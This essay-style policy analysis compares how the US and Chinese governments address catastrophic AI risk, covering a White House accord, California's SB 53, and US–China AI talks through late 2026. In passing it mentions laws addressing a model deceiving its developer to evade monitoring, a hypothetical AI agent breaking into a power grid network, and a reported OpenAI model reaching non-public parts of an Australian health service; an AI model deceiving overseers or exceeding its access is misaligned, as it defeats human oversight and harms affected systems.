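*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also reports these dates. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses one will not have broken the law.

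The controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and make sure that models don't get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". They address danger from the model's own behaviour rather than from hackers or spies. This is probably the closest the second Trump administration has come to treating loss of control as its responsibility, although a model getting into the wrong network is much less serious than one that humanity can never switch off.

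Trump also created a task force on AI policy. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the task force has 120 days to describe AI's risks and opportunities, and aims partly to prevent overregulation. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

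On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). This makes the term ambiguous, much as *anquan* is in Chinese. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but an American official who warns about "Super Intelligence" may now mean any AI, including a chatbot.

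### Congress and California

Some members of Congress are much more explicit about catastrophe than the White House. *The Frontier Act*, a House bill from July 2026, defines a "critical safety incident" to include harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a frontier model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Another proposal is called the AI Kill Switch Act. But bills are easy to introduce, and thousands never become law.

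California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold used in Biden's order. Its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The causes it lists include weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades its developer's control.

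This is a binding duty whose stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe, and China has no equivalent. But the duty is modest. California doesn't approve models before release, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

The Trump administration dislikes state AI laws and wants one light national standard. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Other parts of US government also took different positions that year. The vice-president mocked hand-wringing about safety, while one state made companies plan for losing control of their models.

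### A worried public and a confident government

Since January 2025, federal policy has seemed to reflect less concern about AI than the American public feels. In polls from autumn 2026, most adults said AI was moving too fast, and most were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. At the time, federal officials were asking companies to regulate themselves.

Federal officials and the public differ mainly over how fast AI should be developed. Officials have concentrated on misuse, which is also what more Americans fear. But most Americans want independent safety standards even if these slow development. The White House has partly met that demand by promising auditors, but it has not required them by law.

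Politicians face little pressure to close this gap because few voters rank AI among their top issues. A senator is unlikely to lose a seat for ignoring a fear that people express only when pollsters ask about it.

China looks to some extent like the reverse, with a public that is optimistic about AI and a leader, Xi, who talks about losing control of it. Xi was under no obvious popular pressure to raise the subject, and his concern more likely came from the scientists who brief the leadership than from public opinion.

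But the comparison is between Xi's remarks on loss of control and polls about whether AI is useful, so it doesn't show that he worries more about a catastrophe than the public does. People in China may also be calm partly because they trust their government to deal with the risks, while most Americans don't trust theirs to.

China's rules are also weaker than its leader's statements suggest, so in practice Chinese companies face little more pressure to prevent loss of control than American companies do, and less than the companies California regulates.

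In early December 2026, the two governments compare as follows:

| | China | US |
|---|---|---|
| Stated concern | Xi has publicly called for measures against loss of control; TC260 describes it in detail, along with weapons and hacking | Mainly hacking and hostile foreign users; biological weapons in the 2025 plan; models' own behaviour in the accord's December milestones |
| Binding duties | Registration, content rules and ethics review, none of them mainly about catastrophe | No general federal duty; export controls on two models for about three weeks; reporting and planning duties in California |
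| Testing | Compulsory tests mostly cover political content; state-backed bodies run voluntary tests for dangerous abilities | Voluntary federal access for up to 30 days, with a secret hacking test; companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
| Stated priority | Innovation as the "first priority", alongside "equal weight" for development and security | "Global AI dominance", with security but without "overly burdensome regulation" |

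## What do US–China talks reveal about each side's priorities?

In talks about AI, American officials have mostly mentioned misuse by terrorists and hackers, while Xi has mostly said that AI must stay under human control. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on its own AI developers. The talks are a rare case in which both governments discussed the same agenda on the same day, and their separate published accounts show what each chose to mention.

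### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side.

The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They also said the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. Neither side publicly mentioned loss of control, and neither promised anything specific.

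Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published this in nearly the same words. The statement covers the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war, but not the risks of engineered viruses or AI escaping from a laboratory.

Washington conceded almost nothing by making the promise, which was already American policy. Beijing conceded slightly more, since it had not made such a commitment before, despite urging from American officials. But neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check that it is keeping its word.

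Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up a dialogue between their governments. The ministry didn't say what the dialogue would cover.

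Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two countries would agree on best practices to stop "non-state actors" from getting hold of the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That goal covers terrorists and criminals, but not misuse by governments or AI that gets out of control on its own.

Chinese scholars had named more dangers than their government did. On the day Trump arrived, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wanted the two countries to assess the risk of losing control of AI agents. Concordia AI stresses that such views aren't official policy, but they do show that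 Chinese experts had already raised the subject when officials chose to leave it out of their announcement.

### Washington, September 2026

Bessent had expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, he said the US had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

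China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so AI was discussed at the same meeting as tariffs.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of their dialogue on AI's risks and benefits in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical and name no particular risk.

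The US and Chinese accounts differ on what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. Because the two governments published different versions of something so simple, their accounts of private conversations deserve some caution.

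The leaders' own remarks differed more. In Washington, Xi said AI's development must always be under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). At the summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

But Chinese officials didn't dwell on danger either. Two days after Xi got home, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the dialogue as a way to spread AI's benefits and stabilise relations with the US, and didn't mention any risks.

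### Did the November dialogue take place?

As of early December, there appears to be no public report that the dialogue had met. When a journalist asked on 8 October when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs suggested asking the department responsible. By 17 November the governments still hadn't announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Gilad Abiri's column in Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met privately, but they haven't announced any results.

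Bessent set out his aims before the dialogue, in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda was wider than May's. China's public summary of the dialogue didn't list either subject.

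Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this a major achievement of the trip (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The Chinese account doesn't mention such an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. It says Trump wanted more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

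Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a specific military promise, or Xi may have made the promise and preferred not to publicize a limit on his armed forces. Either way, the reported promise is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments published.

| Meeting | Risks US officials named | Risks Chinese officials named | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
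| Geneva, May 2024 | Misuse of AI, including by China | None in detail; they objected to US restrictions | Nothing specific |
| Lima, November 2024 | AI making the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Human control over that decision |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Terrorists and criminals obtaining powerful models | None in the official announcement | A government dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI incidents that affect national security | AI outside human control | An incident channel, and a dialogue in November |
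| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI taking major military action by itself | Security risks, and AI outside human control | Human involvement in military decisions, according to the US only |

The accounts match what the two governments say at home. US officials have mostly worried about hacking and hostile users, while Xi has talked about control. But the phrase "human control" is as vague in diplomacy as in Chinese domestic documents.

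### Chinese suspicion of American warnings

Many people in China suspect that American talk of AI safety is partly a way to hold their country back. Their main evidence is export controls. Since October 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has tightened the rules several times.

The US again restricted Chinese access to chips on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new measures also covered chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) notes that Washington had ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products earlier that month. The US also signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries. Asked about the declaration, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that nobody should form "closed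 and exclusive" circles (封闭排他的小圈子) in AI.

US chip controls make even a sincere safety proposal look like an attempt to keep China behind, so a Chinese official who truly fears losing control of AI might still refuse it. Suppose the best Chinese laboratory is eight months behind the best American one, and both governments agree to pause training new models for six months. The Chinese laboratory will still be eight months behind when the pause ends, and if American companies spent the pause installing chips that Chinese companies can't buy, the gap will grow once training restarts.

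Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports cooperation on loss of control, cyberattacks and nuclear command. But she says China won't accept "being folded passively" into risk-assessment systems that the US has designed alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

American officials have said many things that support the sceptics. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

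These remarks and the chip controls are good evidence that Washington wants to stay ahead of China. They are much weaker evidence that American warnings of catastrophe are insincere, because most of those warnings come from scientists and companies, not from the officials who write export rules. ABC News reported that Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in September and that OpenAI also scaled back its AI development. A company would be unlikely to slow its own work if it had made up the danger to hold back Chinese rivals.

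When he announced Anthropic's slowdown, Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and endanger national security. A person can be afraid of both AI and China, even if a reader in Beijing could take the warning as confirming their suspicions.

### American suspicion of Chinese motives

Some Americans have the opposite worry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, has argued that Beijing uses safety talks to win concessions.

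The obvious concession would be for the US to loosen its chip controls. China could gain from attending the AI talks without asking for this, if American officials delayed a new chip rule to avoid spoiling the next meeting.

Some evidence supports this suspicion. Chinese officials raised American restrictions in Geneva, and in 2026 they discussed AI and tariffs in the same meetings with the same American negotiators, which makes it easy to trade one for the other. But the US agreed to this arrangement, and Bessent, who led the American side, is also a finance minister.

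China doesn't seem to have gained much from the talks so far. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls stayed out of the September discussions. The US then tightened those controls just before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi met Trump anyway. Ng (2026) found in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was unresolved. Perhaps the US would have imposed stricter controls without a summit to protect, but nobody outside the US government can check that.

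Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence. If so, access to such chips may tempt Beijing less than critics of the talks assume.

People who favour dialogue mostly propose steps that wouldn't require concessions or much trust. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggests narrower steps, such as exchanges on how to test models and joint exercises for AI emergencies. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could get in the way.

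Their best argument is that communication could prevent misunderstandings. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network during a badly designed test, Chinese officials might mistake it for the start of a cyberattack and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, which would benefit the US even if Beijing's motives were entirely cynical.

The warning would work only if Chinese officials believed it. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when to report an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. The governments also haven't said who will staff the channel. McGuire's concern and LaRoche's are compatible, because talks could be worth having and still go badly if American negotiators gave up something valuable to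 get them.

### Did America's lead make the talks possible?

During the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead, according to a copy of his remarks on the blog awesomecapital (*Bessent: AI talks with China possible because of US lead*, 2026).

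He could be right that the lead helped. A country that is behind has reason to want information about models it can't yet build, and might hope to slow the leader down. The leader can talk with less fear of being outmanoeuvred.

But the timing counts against the US lead as the main explanation. The US was ahead when the Geneva talks took place in May 2024, and it stayed ahead for the next two years without further talks, so something else must have changed by May 2026. Anthropic had just announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials in both countries, and Trump and Xi were trying to preserve a trade truce. Chinese models had also come closer to the frontier.

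It is also unclear why a Chinese lead would have prevented talks. If China had the most dangerous models, Washington would presumably be keener to discuss how to control them.

Bessent had a political reason to credit the American lead for the talks, because doing so let him defend talking to a rival while rejecting any suggestion that the US should slow down. His remark is therefore better evidence of how the administration justifies the talks than of why China agreed to them. It also treats the lead as a condition for safety talks, which implies that the administration puts staying ahead before safety.

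### Cheap statements and costly ones

Rivalry gives both governments reasons to say things about AI risk that they don't believe, and to keep quiet about things they do.

American officials have reason to play down the danger of American models, because admitting it would strengthen calls for a slowdown, which Trump says would help China catch up. They also have reason to exaggerate the danger of Chinese models. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

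China gains from sounding responsible, especially when the US doesn't. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi may well have meant it, but he would have had good reason to give the same speech even if he didn't care about AI risk.

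A government's call for human control of AI is weak evidence that it is seriously worried about catastrophe, because the call is uncontroversial and an unworried government would often make it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 50% probability that a government is seriously worried. A worried government would call for human control 95% of the time, and an unworried one 80% of the time. After hearing the call, the observer should raise the probability only to about 54%.

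Suppose the government delays its own best model by six months. A worried government might do that 30% of the time and an unworried one 3% of the time. An observer who started at 50% should then put the probability that the government is worried at about 91%.

A policy that hurts the country adopting it is good evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk only if other motives can't easily explain it. Chip controls cost American companies sales, but a US government with no concern about extinction from AI might still impose them to weaken a military rival. China's draft controls on AI exports could also be explained without any concern about extinction.

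By this standard, none of the promises in the talks is strong evidence of fear. Agreeing to a dialogue requires little of either government. Using the incident channel could be much harder than announcing it, because the first government to send an alert would be admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what its models can do. An OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June 2026, and according to Information Age, Australia's government didn't find out until September. If a close ally had to wait three months, Beijing might have to wait longer. A prompt warning from either side about an embarrassing incident would therefore be much better evidence of its priorities than anything Trump or Xi has said at a summit.

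Abiri notes that the channel would only help after something had gone wrong. He wants the two governments to talk next about what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Companies in both countries would have to spend time and money complying with such rules.

The lack of promises that require sacrifice doesn't prove that either government is indifferent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both have an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but that competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Each might accept a six-month delay if it could be sure that the other would do the same. As long as neither can check, both will keep building AI, and their behavior will look the same whether or not they are worried.
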